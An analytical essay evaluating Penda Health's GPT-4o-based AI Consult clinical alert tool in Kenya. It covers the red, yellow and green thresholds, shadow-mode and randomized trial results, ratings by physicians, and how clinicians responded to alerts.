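Penda first tried simpler software, building decision trees for some common conditions into its electronic health record in 2019–20. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that adherence to guidelines rose from the national level of 40% to over 90% within a year, though Penda was making other improvements at the same time. But the decision trees covered few conditions, and gaps remained in history taking and diagnosis.

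In February 2024 Penda introduced the first version of AI Consult, which could cover far more. The clinician clicked a button during the visit, chose what to get feedback on, such as the notes or the treatment plan, and read the model's reply. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. In *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), OpenAI, which makes the language model, attributes the limited uptake to clinicians having to ask for help and interrupt the visit. A more serious problem with an optional safety check is that clinicians are least likely to ask about errors they don't suspect.

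### Two reviews of the same tool

Penda's quality team audited 100 randomly chosen replies from the first version, scoring them from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). It gave 64 a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and could not judge the remaining one because the visit had too little documentation. The team found no unsafe advice.

A larger review, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), was less reassuring. A panel of physicians examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8%). Of these recommendations, 67 appeared in the final notes. In 118 encounters, the clinician's first draft contained a risk that was fully removed in the final notes. Clinicians changed nothing in 917 encounters (62%).

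Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between the two reviews. If 7.8% of replies had been harmful, a random sample of 99 would contain no harmful ones only about one time in 3,000. The audit's definition of harm wasn't narrow either, since its examples included encouraging unnecessary tests. Penda's own staff may have judged the tool more leniently, or the tool may have changed between the audit and the summer.

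The panel also found that the advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of encounters, all but 14. The advice must therefore have agreed with the guidelines in at least 101 of the 115 encounters where it was harmful. Agreement with guidelines is evidently a weak measure of safety, perhaps because a standard treatment for a disease can still be wrong for a particular patient.

Clinicians changed their notes in only 38% of encounters, yet 58% of the harmful recommendations appeared in the final notes. Agweyu and colleagues describe the uptake of harmful and beneficial advice as asymmetric. This asymmetry would be worrying if clinicians took up harmful advice more readily than beneficial advice, but some harmful recommendations may have matched what the clinician already planned.

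### From a typed field to a colour

The second version, from January 2025, runs in the background of every visit. Whenever the clinician finishes typing in an important field and moves to another, the software sends everything in the record so far, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. It also sends instructions for one of five stages of the visit: vital signs and main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis, or treatment. The model returns a single colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.

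Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a ringing bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician can leave the decision as it was. If the clinician changes the entry, the model checks it again and may return a different colour.

One mother brought in a two-year-old who had vomited four times. A blood test showed low haemoglobin and unusually small red cells, both signs of anaemia, but the clinician entered only "tonsillitis, acute bacterial" as the diagnosis. A red pop-up flagged the anaemia and recommended looking for a cause, such as iron deficiency. The clinician then added iron deficiency anaemia to the record.

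The alert did not flag the tonsillitis diagnosis, although the child had no fever and a rapid test for streptococcal bacteria was negative. A clinician who has just fixed the problem named in a pop-up could easily assume that the rest of the entry is fine.

Yellow alerts are usually about smaller gaps. In one case, a clinician had ordered only a urine test for a woman with vaginal itching and discharge. The yellow alert suggested adding a vaginal swab, and the clinician ordered one.

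### Thresholds written in words

The prompt (the instructions to the model) defines each colour separately for each stage. The definitions of yellow and red are roughly as follows.

| Stage | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs and main complaint | Some essential vital signs missing, or a worrying complaint without clear signs of an emergency | Possible emergency, or no vital signs at all |
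| Clinical notes | Adequate, but more detail would help | Critical omission or major contradiction, such as "no fever" beside a temperature of 40 °C |
| Tests | Useful test missing, or low-value test ordered | Essential test missing, or clearly inappropriate test ordered |
| Diagnosis | Plausible but unconfirmed | Incompatible with the findings, or an important diagnosis missing |
| Treatment | Minor change advisable, or a drug of doubtful value, such as cough syrup | Unsafe or unnecessary drug, wrong dose, or essential treatment missing |

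The prompt also gives examples of each colour. In the yellow example for the diagnosis stage, the clinician has diagnosed appendicitis in a 16-year-old with mild tenderness on the lower right side of the abdomen. The diagnosis is plausible but needs a scan or a surgeon's opinion. In the red example, the clinician has diagnosed a simple bladder infection in a woman with fever and pain in her side, but the findings point to a kidney infection.

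Penda intended red for cases where harm is either likely or severe, so the colour covers problems of very different urgency. The prompt calls for red when a heavily pregnant woman has a headache, blurred vision and a blood pressure of 170/110, which may be an emergency. It also calls for red when a clinician treats a cough correctly but leaves the patient's anaemia off the list of diagnoses, an omission that deserves attention but is usually less urgent.

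Penda makes red rarer or more common by rewriting the prompt. In the prompt for clinical notes, it mentions a "dialed-up threshold" and tells the model not to use red for tangential gaps, such as a missing sexual history in a patient with a mild sore throat. An experienced clinician can read this rule and disagree with it, which is hardly possible with a sepsis threshold of 37. But the wording doesn't show how many visits will be marked red, so Penda could find out only by running the prompt on real notes.

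Written rules can also contradict one another. One line of the prompt for vital signs assigns yellow to a breathing complaint when the record lacks a respiratory rate or an oxygen reading. A later line and one of the examples assign red to the same omission. The model has to resolve the conflict, so no one can predict from the prompt which colour a particular patient will get.

### What went wrong in testing

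Penda first planned to call the model only when a patient left the room for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the next steps to the patient and found it awkward to take them back. Penda therefore moved the check to when the clinician leaves a field.

This caused a new fault. If a red alert about the vital signs appeared while the clinician was still typing the notes, acknowledging it counted as leaving the notes field. The software then sent the half-written notes to the model, which could return another red because they were incomplete. Clinicians got stuck in a cycle of pop-ups until engineers stopped acknowledgements from triggering a check.

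Red also appeared too often for missing parts of the patient's history. The requests were not unreasonable, but meeting them all would have required Penda's clinicians to drastically change how they wrote their notes, so Penda chose a more lenient threshold. Missing vital signs still triggered a red, since clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Even then, the tool prompted clinicians for measurements that Penda doesn't routinely record, such as children's blood pressure, according to OpenAI.

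The earliest design had only red pop-ups. It could not flag a moderate problem without interrupting clinicians, so Penda added the yellow bell. The early design also showed nothing when the model found no problems, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. The green tick shows that the check has finished.

After the launch, staff who watched clinicians at work found a problem that testing had missed. Replies often came too late to be useful because so many clinics were calling the model at once. Engineers reworked the code, which brought the average reply time below three seconds.

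Clinicians could give each reply a thumbs up or thumbs down. About 13% of their ratings were negative in the first two weeks, when Penda was still revising the prompts, and between 4% and 7% in later weeks. The revisions probably helped, but clinicians rated only one reply in eight, and those who had lost patience with the tool may have stopped rating it.

Some clinicians still had complaints in a survey at the end of the study. One got red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep any medicine down. Another got a red alert for "incomplete" treatment after giving a single immediate dose. A third said that the tool kept changing its approach to the patient's care. Every check starts a new conversation in which the model doesn't see its earlier advice, which may explain the changes.

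### Testing the colours against physicians' ratings

To test the colours, Korom and colleagues compared them with the judgement of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya. The physicians read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits and rated each stage of the visit from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The physicians didn't know about AI Consult or which clinicians had it. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians.

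Half of Penda's clinicians had the tool. For the other half it ran in shadow mode, where the model assigned colours to their visits but the clinicians didn't see them. The table shows the share of visits with an error at each stage, grouped by the last colour the model gave for that stage.

| Stage | Ended red | Ended yellow | Ended green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
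| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

For history, diagnosis and treatment, errors became more common from green to yellow and from yellow to red, and the differences are too large to be due to chance. The colours therefore carry real information about errors, which clinicians' responses to Epic's drug alerts could not show for that system's tiers. But the colours separate good visits from bad ones only moderately, since an error was about twice as likely in red as in green.

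The physicians found a diagnostic error in fewer than half of the visits that ended red for diagnosis. Some of the other reds were probably false alarms that a clinician had seen and rightly rejected. Others may have deserved red under Penda's rules without being errors by the physicians' standard. The prompt assigns red to any unlisted anaemia, but the physicians' scale counts a missing diagnosis as an error only if it is "critical" (a score of 2), not if it is "important" (a score of 3).

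Most of the remaining treatment errors were in visits that ended yellow. Judging by the widths of the confidence intervals, the treatment figures come from roughly 550 red, 1,800 yellow and 500 green visits, apparently all from the main part of the study. If so, nearly two-thirds of the visits with treatment errors ended yellow and only about a quarter ended red. Penda made yellow optional to avoid alert fatigue, so clinicians can ignore the tier with the most treatment errors.

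### Why the colours failed for tests

For tests, the error rate was about 30% for all three colours. The estimate for red is imprecise (confidence interval 20% to 41%) because few visits ended red at this stage. But many visits ended yellow or green, and the error rates for those two were almost equal.

How the physicians scored tests explains at least part of this. On their scale, leaving out a helpful test counted as an error, but ordering too many tests never did, because it could lower the score only to 3. The prompt treats both as faults. If a clinician ordered a stool test for a cough, the model was supposed to return red, but a physician who agreed that the test was pointless would still have recorded no error. Physicians noted unjustified tests in about 15% of visits.

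The result therefore doesn't prove that the model judged tests badly. A fairer comparison would count unnecessary tests as errors or look only at alerts about missing tests. Until someone makes that comparison, Penda has no good evidence that clinicians should pay attention to the colour for tests.

### How far the physicians agreed

The physicians often disagreed. Two of them independently rated 1,387 of the visits, and their scores were within one point in 66% to 78% of cases, depending on the stage. Agreement on whether there was an error was much weaker. Korom and colleagues measured it with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.22 for treatment to 0.29 for tests.

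Physicians found treatment errors in about half of all visits, so two physicians would agree about half the time by chance. A kappa of 0.22 means that they agreed in about 61% of visits, which makes their ratings a weak standard for testing the colours.

Random disagreement makes the colours look less accurate than they are. If a physician wrongly records an error in a green visit, or misses one in a red visit, the recorded error rates for the two colours move closer together. The true gap may therefore be wider than the table shows.

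Limitations shared by the model and the physicians have the opposite effect. Both had only the notes, so a clinician who examined a child thoroughly but wrote little could get a red alert from the model and a poor rating from the physicians. Neither could detect when a clinician had recorded a finding wrongly.

Korom and colleagues also had two newer OpenAI models rate the visits. These models agreed with the physicians on treatment errors more closely (a kappa of about 0.34) than the physicians did with one another. Such models could check every visit at low cost, but they come from the same company as the model that assigned the colours and may miss the same errors.

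In a later randomized trial at Penda, six Kenyan family physicians reviewed the advice in 1,000 replies that came with red alerts. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports that the panel considered 91.8% of the replies definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The 4.2% looks better than the 7.8% for the first version, although the two reviews used different scales and different kinds of replies. The review also doesn't show whether the colours were accurate, because advice can be good even when the gap it addresses is too minor for a pop-up.

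### What green does not guarantee

The prompt defines a green diagnosis as one where the clinician "may safely proceed". Physicians found errors in one in five of those diagnoses and in one in three of the treatments that ended with a green rating. By the same rough calculation from the confidence intervals, more than a quarter of the visits with diagnostic errors had ended with a green rating.

Not all of these errors were dangerous. A treatment could score 2 because the antibiotic was broader than necessary, and some of the errors may have been the physicians' own misjudgements. But Penda's safety reports include three cases in which the tool failed to prevent harm. In one, the clinician prescribed a drug that is unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy. In another, a positive test for the stomach infection *Helicobacter pylori* was missed, and in the third, a child was wrongly diagnosed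 with a peptic ulcer. Korom and colleagues don't give the colours for these cases, but the tool did not suggest a safer alternative in any of them.

Green can mean only that the model found no serious fault in what the clinician typed. It can't confirm that the clinician asked the right questions or felt the abdomen properly. Nobody tested whether clinicians became less careful after seeing a green tick. Radiologists in Germany may have become less careful with mammograms that software tagged "normal". Penda added the tick to stop clinicians from waiting, and a grey "check complete" would have done that without suggesting approval.

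### When the model changes

GPT-4o was already an old model when Korom and colleagues published their results, and newer models have since far surpassed it. Their study used a version from August 2024, and the later trial used what Agweyu and colleagues describe as the May 2025 release. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because models that reason at length before answering would have replied too late. Agweyu and colleagues warn that their results apply to a specific model and should serve as a benchmark for that time, not a fixed estimate of what such tools can do.

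Penda can switch models easily because AI Consult uses a general model with a long prompt and no special training. But Penda adjusted the prompt based on GPT-4o's responses. With the same prompt, another model could apply "critical omission" more strictly and mark many yellow visits red. Before switching, Penda would need to run the new model in shadow mode, count how often it assigns each colour and have physicians rate a new sample.

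A better model would probably miss fewer errors, but Penda would still have to decide how often to interrupt clinicians. If the model found every treatment error that the physicians found, and Penda wanted a red alert for each, clinicians would get a pop-up in about half of all visits for treatment errors alone.

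## AI Consult in Kenya: whether clinicians acted on the red alerts

A clinician who gets a red pop-up from AI Consult must acknowledge it but can then continue without changing anything. Two studies at Penda Health measured what clinicians did next. During the first, in early 2025, Penda coached clinicians to act on red alerts and told them how they compared with their colleagues. The second was a randomized trial that began four days after the first ended and added no incentives to use the tool.

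### A comparison group with hidden alerts

Korom and colleagues analysed 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda had randomly given the tool to 57 clinicians, about half of those in each clinic. For the other 49, the tool ran in shadow mode, with its colours hidden.

The hidden colours matter because some reds clear without any alert. The notes may be red before the clinician has typed the examination findings, then green at the next check because the findings have been added. In a study that followed only clinicians who could see the alerts, these changes would also have looked like effects of the alerts.

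Penda's main measure was the share of visits left in red, meaning the last check was still red in at least one category. A high share could mean clinicians hadn't noticed the alerts, hadn't read them, or had read them and disagreed.

At first the alerts made almost no difference. In both groups, 35–40% of visits ended in red. Penda's staff reviewed the red alerts, found that most were sound, and decided to push clinicians harder to respond.

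### Coaching, champions and rankings

The push began in March. At teaching sessions, senior staff presented visits in which a colleague had acted on a red alert and discussed how this had improved the patient's care. Each clinic had a peer champion, a strong clinician who showed the others how to use the tool well. Penda also told every clinician with the tool their left-in-red rate and which tenth of their colleagues it placed them in, and many were surprised by how they compared.

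The staff also found that some clinicians were used to writing up visits afterwards, when the patient might already have collected the medicine. A red alert about the dose then came too late to be much use, so Penda coached these clinicians to type during the visit.

By the end of the study, clinicians who could see the alerts left about 20% of visits in red, while the comparison group still left about 40%.

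Some of the improvement may have come from clinicians starting to see the alerts in time, rather than from coaching. Red alerts had not reliably appeared on the screen in the first weeks, and engineers sped up the tool's replies during February. Everyone with the tool got both the repairs and the coaching, so the study can't separate their effects.

Not everyone improved. Among clinicians at the 10th percentile, who left some of the fewest visits in red, the rate fell from 20% to 0%. Those at the 90th percentile slipped back towards the end of the study. Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians were generally disengaged, but some may have had good reasons to disagree with the model. Nobody reviewed their decisions separately.

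### Fewer reds at the first check

Clinicians with the tool also got fewer red alerts over time. The share of their visits in which the first check was red in any category fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% in the comparison group. Changes to the prompts probably don't explain the drop, since they should have lowered the rate in both groups.

This accounts for much of the gap in visits left in red. At the end of the study, the two groups differed by 10 to 15 percentage points at the first check and by 20 points at the last. So roughly half or more of the final gap seems to come from avoiding alerts in the first place, and the rest from clinicians' responses to alerts on the screen. This split is approximate because a category can also start green and end red.

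Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians were learning from the tool to avoid common mistakes. Earlier alerts in the same visit probably don't explain the decline in history taking, because few alerts come before it. They might fully explain the improvement in the first check for treatment, since they could have led the clinician to a better diagnosis.

It is less clear what the clinicians learned. They may have started asking about danger signs they used to skip, or they may have learned which phrases the model checks for in the notes. Researchers could find out by watching them with patients, or by switching the tool off for some of them and seeing whether their prescribing gets worse.

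### Fewer errors and longer visits

The physicians who rated a sample of the visits found fewer errors in the group with the tool, especially after the coaching began. The table shows the relative reduction in errors, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Type of error | February | March and April |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
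| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

The reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance in February, but not in March and April. Because the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap, the study is weaker evidence that coaching helped than that the tool helped.

In visits with at least one red alert for the relevant category, the reductions were larger, at 31.5% for diagnosis and 18.0% for treatment. This is consistent with the red alerts contributing to the reductions.

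Clinicians with the tool made 12.7% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer for every 14 visits, but physicians still found treatment errors in about half of those clinicians' visits.

Visits also took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 minutes without it. The two groups took about the same time when the model had run only a few checks, and the gap widened as the number of checks rose, so clinicians were probably spending the extra time on the tool's feedback. If every visit took 3.4 minutes longer, avoiding one treatment error would take about 48 minutes of clinicians' time. That is a lot of time to prevent a missing piece of follow-up advice, but very little to prevent a missed pneumonia. Across Penda's 1,000 or more daily visits, the extra time would add up to nearly 60 hours a day.

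Patients did not clearly benefit. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those in the group with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda had answers from fewer than two in five patients.

### Two deaths after red alerts

Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, two of them about patients who died. In the comparison group, a clinician saw a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The model returned several red alerts calling for a closer look at the heart and lungs, but the clinician saw none of them because the tool was running in shadow mode.

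The other patient was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The clinician had AI Consult, and the model returned several red alerts advising the clinician to recheck the infant's breathing and give oxygen. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. The visit took place early in the first month, before Penda tracked acknowledgements and while red alerts were still unreliable.

Korom and colleagues consider both deaths potentially preventable if clinicians had seen and followed the alerts. A red alert alone is weak evidence that a death was preventable, because about 40% of all visits in the comparison group ended with one. The alerts in these two cases are stronger evidence because they identified the right problem, but nobody can know whether acting on them would have saved either patient.

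The first death also shows a drawback of shadow mode, which is usually a cautious way to test software. The clinician had no more warning than one without the tool, even though the tool had generated an alert. A future study could show clinicians in both groups the alerts about possible emergencies and hide only the rest. This would make the comparison less clean, but the tradeoff seems worthwhile.

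### How clinicians answered 1,000 red alerts

The second study, a randomized trial by Agweyu and colleagues, ran from April to July 2025 at all 16 Penda clinics. It covered 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, 52 with the tool and 51 without it. The researchers added no incentives or enforcement because they wanted to measure the tool's effect in routine care.

A panel of Kenyan family physicians rated 91.8% of 1,000 red-alert replies as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The panel also found that clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. It then judged whether each clinician's decision to follow the advice or not was clinically justified.

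| Clinician's response | Cases | Justified, according to the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

Overall, the panel considered 71.6% of the decisions unjustified, but in 487 of those 716 decisions the clinician had followed part of the advice. A reply may recommend several things, such as taking the temperature again, ordering a blood test and stopping an antibiotic. A clinician who did two of them counted as partly following the advice, and the panel evidently thought that this was seldom enough.

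The panel may have been too strict. Its members saw the model's advice when they judged each decision, and having just rated that advice as sound, they may have found it hard to accept a different plan. They also had only the record to explain the clinician's choice. A clinician might skip a recommended test because the patient couldn't afford it, a real possibility at Penda, where patients paid cash for more than two-fifths of the visits in the earlier study. Unless the clinician wrote down that reason, the decision would look careless to the panel.

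But strictness probably doesn't explain why clinicians followed none of the advice in 232 cases, even though a red alert is supposed to mark the most serious problems. The panel found only 18 of those decisions justified.

### Why the raw and adjusted results point different ways

The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment failed if a patient came back with the same unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a hospital or other higher-level facility, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants who didn't know which clinicians had the tool phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and the panel decided which events counted as treatment failures.

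Treatment failed slightly more often with the tool (102 of 4,693 patients, 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, 2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The likely reason is that the two groups were spread differently across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic treated 23% of the patients in the tool group and 9% of the others, while the Pipeline clinic treated 2% of the tool group and 13% of the others. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with more patients there will look worse whatever the tool does.

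Suppose there are only two clinics and 1,000 patients in each group. At the first clinic, treatment fails for 4% of patients without the tool and 3% with it. At the second, it fails for 1% without the tool and 0.5% with it. The tool helps at both clinics, but if 800 of the tool group and 200 of the comparison group attend the first clinic, there will be 25 failures with the tool (24 + 1) and 16 without it (8 + 8).

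The adjusted result is the better guide because it compares patients at the same clinics. The article doesn't give failure rates for each clinic, though, so the explanation remains an inference. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, making the clinics look more alike.

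The confidence interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of treatment failure to an 8% increase, or from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The raw number of failures was slightly higher with the tool, though readers could take NPR's figure to mean it was lower.

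### What the trial could detect

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. The earlier study suggests why this was a lot to expect from a tool that checks notes.

Physicians in that study found treatment errors in more than half of visits without the tool, yet treatment failed for only 2% of patients in the trial. Even if errors caused every failure, fewer than one error in 25 would have led to a failure. The tool reduced treatment errors by about 13%, so if the errors it prevented were no more dangerous than the rest, failures would have fallen by at most 13%, from 2.0% to about 1.7%.

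Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference. The benefit could be larger if red alerts mainly prevent the most dangerous errors, as Penda intended, but the trial can't show whether they do.

### Why patients did no better

The low failure rate is enough to explain the inconclusive result. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out that many primary care patients have conditions that get better on their own. The trial also excluded patients who needed emergency treatment on arrival, for whom a red alert might have mattered most.

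The true effect might also be small, perhaps because clinicians didn't act on the alerts often enough. The panel's review and the length of the visits both support this. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, whereas clinicians in the earlier study had spent over three minutes longer on visits with the tool. The two studies may have measured time differently, but the trial's clinicians probably didn't work through the alerts as thoroughly. Agweyu and colleagues had found a similar problem at Penda when they reviewed the tool's first version. In 420 encounters, clinicians continued with a potentially harmful plan, although the tool had given helpful advice in 362 of them.

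The comparison group may also have improved. The trial used the same clinic network as the earlier study and assigned clinicians to new groups, so some of those without the tool had probably just spent 11 weeks using it. If they had learned from the alerts, which Korom and colleagues describe as a benefit, the two groups would have been more alike and the trial would have underestimated the tool's effect.

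Agweyu and colleagues suggest that care at Penda was already good, since the network has regular audits, peer review and feedback. This is only partly convincing. Penda's clinicians may well do better than those elsewhere in Kenya, but they still made frequent treatment errors. Good basic care could still explain why so few of those errors led to treatment failure.

The most worrying explanation is that the notes improved more than the care. The panel also rated 2,000 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the notes and the treatment plan were each about 70% higher with the tool. But the specific actions that the researchers counted changed little. Among patients with a fever, 76% got antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it. Clinicians with the tool diagnosed slightly fewer new cases of high blood pressure and started treatment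 in 17% of them, compared with 24% without the tool. All of these differences could be due to chance, and some of the groups were small.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation more directly at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Health workers got feedback from a language model and changed their prescribing for more than half of their patients. Academic physicians who read the notes afterwards preferred the plans made with the model's help. Physicians at the clinics, who examined the same patients, saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. The feedback also changed which laboratory tests patients had, but did not significantly increase how often the tests detected disease.

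However, better notes can't fully explain the results at Penda. Physicians in the first study found fewer wrong medicines in the group with the tool, and prescribing a medicine involves more than how the notes are worded. In the trial, antibiotic spending fell by about 15 US cents per patient, nearly four times the cost of running the model.

Better prescribing could make the outcome look worse. In the first study, among patients who physicians thought had received inappropriate medicines, 7.9% later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Patients may be less satisfied when they go home without an antibiotic, even if they don't need one. If some of them come back, a correct decision could be counted as a treatment failure.

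### A target that clinicians can meet on paper

The left-in-red rate has the same weakness, because the model's rating is based only on what the clinician types. If the alert is red because the record has no breathing rate, the clinician can clear it by counting the child's breaths for a minute or by typing a plausible number. If it is red because the examination contradicts the diagnosis, the clinician can clear it by examining the patient again or by deleting the conflicting finding.

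Nobody has shown that Penda's clinicians did this, but Penda ranked them by this rate and publicly praised those who did well, which gave them a reason to clear the red as quickly as possible. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target.

Some of the results are consistent with clinicians writing their notes to satisfy the model. Errors in history and examination fell the most, and these are the easiest to fix by typing more. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Two OpenAI models that rated the visits found a reduction of about 46% in history errors, compared with 32% for physician raters. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that Goodhart's law could explain such gaps, since a language model was also checking the notes during the visit. But clinicians who had started asking more questions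 would probably also write fuller notes.

Some red alerts are false alarms, so even an honest clinician shouldn't aim to leave no visits in red. A clinician who leaves none is probably accepting some of the false ones. Measuring the share of visits left in red also counts a well-reasoned disagreement as a failure. When the best clinicians reached 0%, Penda could reasonably have checked whether they were accepting too many alerts.

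Penda could keep the measure but use it to choose which visits to review instead of to rank clinicians. It could also compare the notes with evidence that is harder to fake, such as what the pharmacy dispensed or a nurse's repeat measurement of vital signs in a few patients.

### What clinicians thought of the tool

In an anonymous survey at the end of the first study, all 36 respondents with the tool said it improved the quality of their care, and 75% said it did so substantially. One wrote that it "acts like a consultant in the room". Another warned that it "improves quality but also can mislead". More than half were only "somewhat satisfied". The 21 clinicians with the tool who didn't respond may have liked it less.

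The most detailed interviews are about the earlier version, which had no coloured alerts and which clinicians had to open themselves. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) combined usage records from February to October 2024 with the views of 42 staff members. Use of the tool rose from 4% to 47% of visits. Several clinicians were at first sceptical or feared it would replace them, but training and support from colleagues gradually won them over.

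The interviews help explain why clinicians might ignore good advice. Some consulted the tool only for difficult cases, and others mainly to confirm what they had already decided. Obong’o and colleagues see a risk that overconfident clinicians won't ask for help. The second version runs its checks automatically, so clinicians no longer have to ask, but a confident clinician can still dismiss the pop-up.

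Clinicians also lost some trust when the advice didn't fit their clinics. The tool recommended medicines that weren't available in Kenya, and it misidentified a local cough syrup as an antibiotic. Clinicians also showed little interest in feedback on their notes. When Penda added an option to request it in September 2024, they chose it in only 1% of the visits in which they used the tool. The second version gives this feedback automatically in every visit.

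Nine of those interviewed thought AI Consult could lengthen visits, while 13 said it saved them from walking to another room to ask a colleague.

Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer who used the coloured version, told NPR that she found its advice helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. She said her team may see five or six patients an hour, often without specialists to turn to. At that pace, correct but unhelpful advice takes time she could spend with a patient.

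### The unmeasured yellow alerts

Njeri's best example involved a yellow alert. A four-month-old boy had a fever and a stuffy nose, and she thought he had a cold. She got an alert about his high heart rate, with an instruction to check his heart. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said the boy would have just gone home without the alert.

Neither study reports how often clinicians opened the yellow bell or what they changed afterwards. The coaching and rankings focused on red alerts, and the trial's panel reviewed only replies that came with red alerts. Yet most of the treatment errors physicians found were in visits that ended with a yellow alert.

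Some indirect evidence suggests that the red alerts were not the only reason for the drop in treatment errors. In March and April, physicians found about 7 fewer treatment errors per 100 visits in the group with the tool. Errors were about 34 percentage points more common in visits that ended red for treatment than in those that ended green, so the tool would have had to move about 20 visits in every 100 from red to green to account for the whole difference. It must have moved fewer than that, because the 20-point gap between the groups covered every category and opened only gradually, and many of the reds probably turned yellow.

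Unless chance exaggerated the drop in errors, clinicians clearing red alerts can't explain all of it. Clinicians may also have acted on yellow alerts, or taken more care in visits where no alert appeared. The fuller notes may also have made the physicians judging the visits more lenient.

Penda probably already has the data to check this, since shadow mode recorded yellow alerts as well as red. It could count how many visits started yellow and ended green in each group, as it did for red. If the two groups were similar, clinicians were probably ignoring the bell, and cases like Njeri's would be rare.
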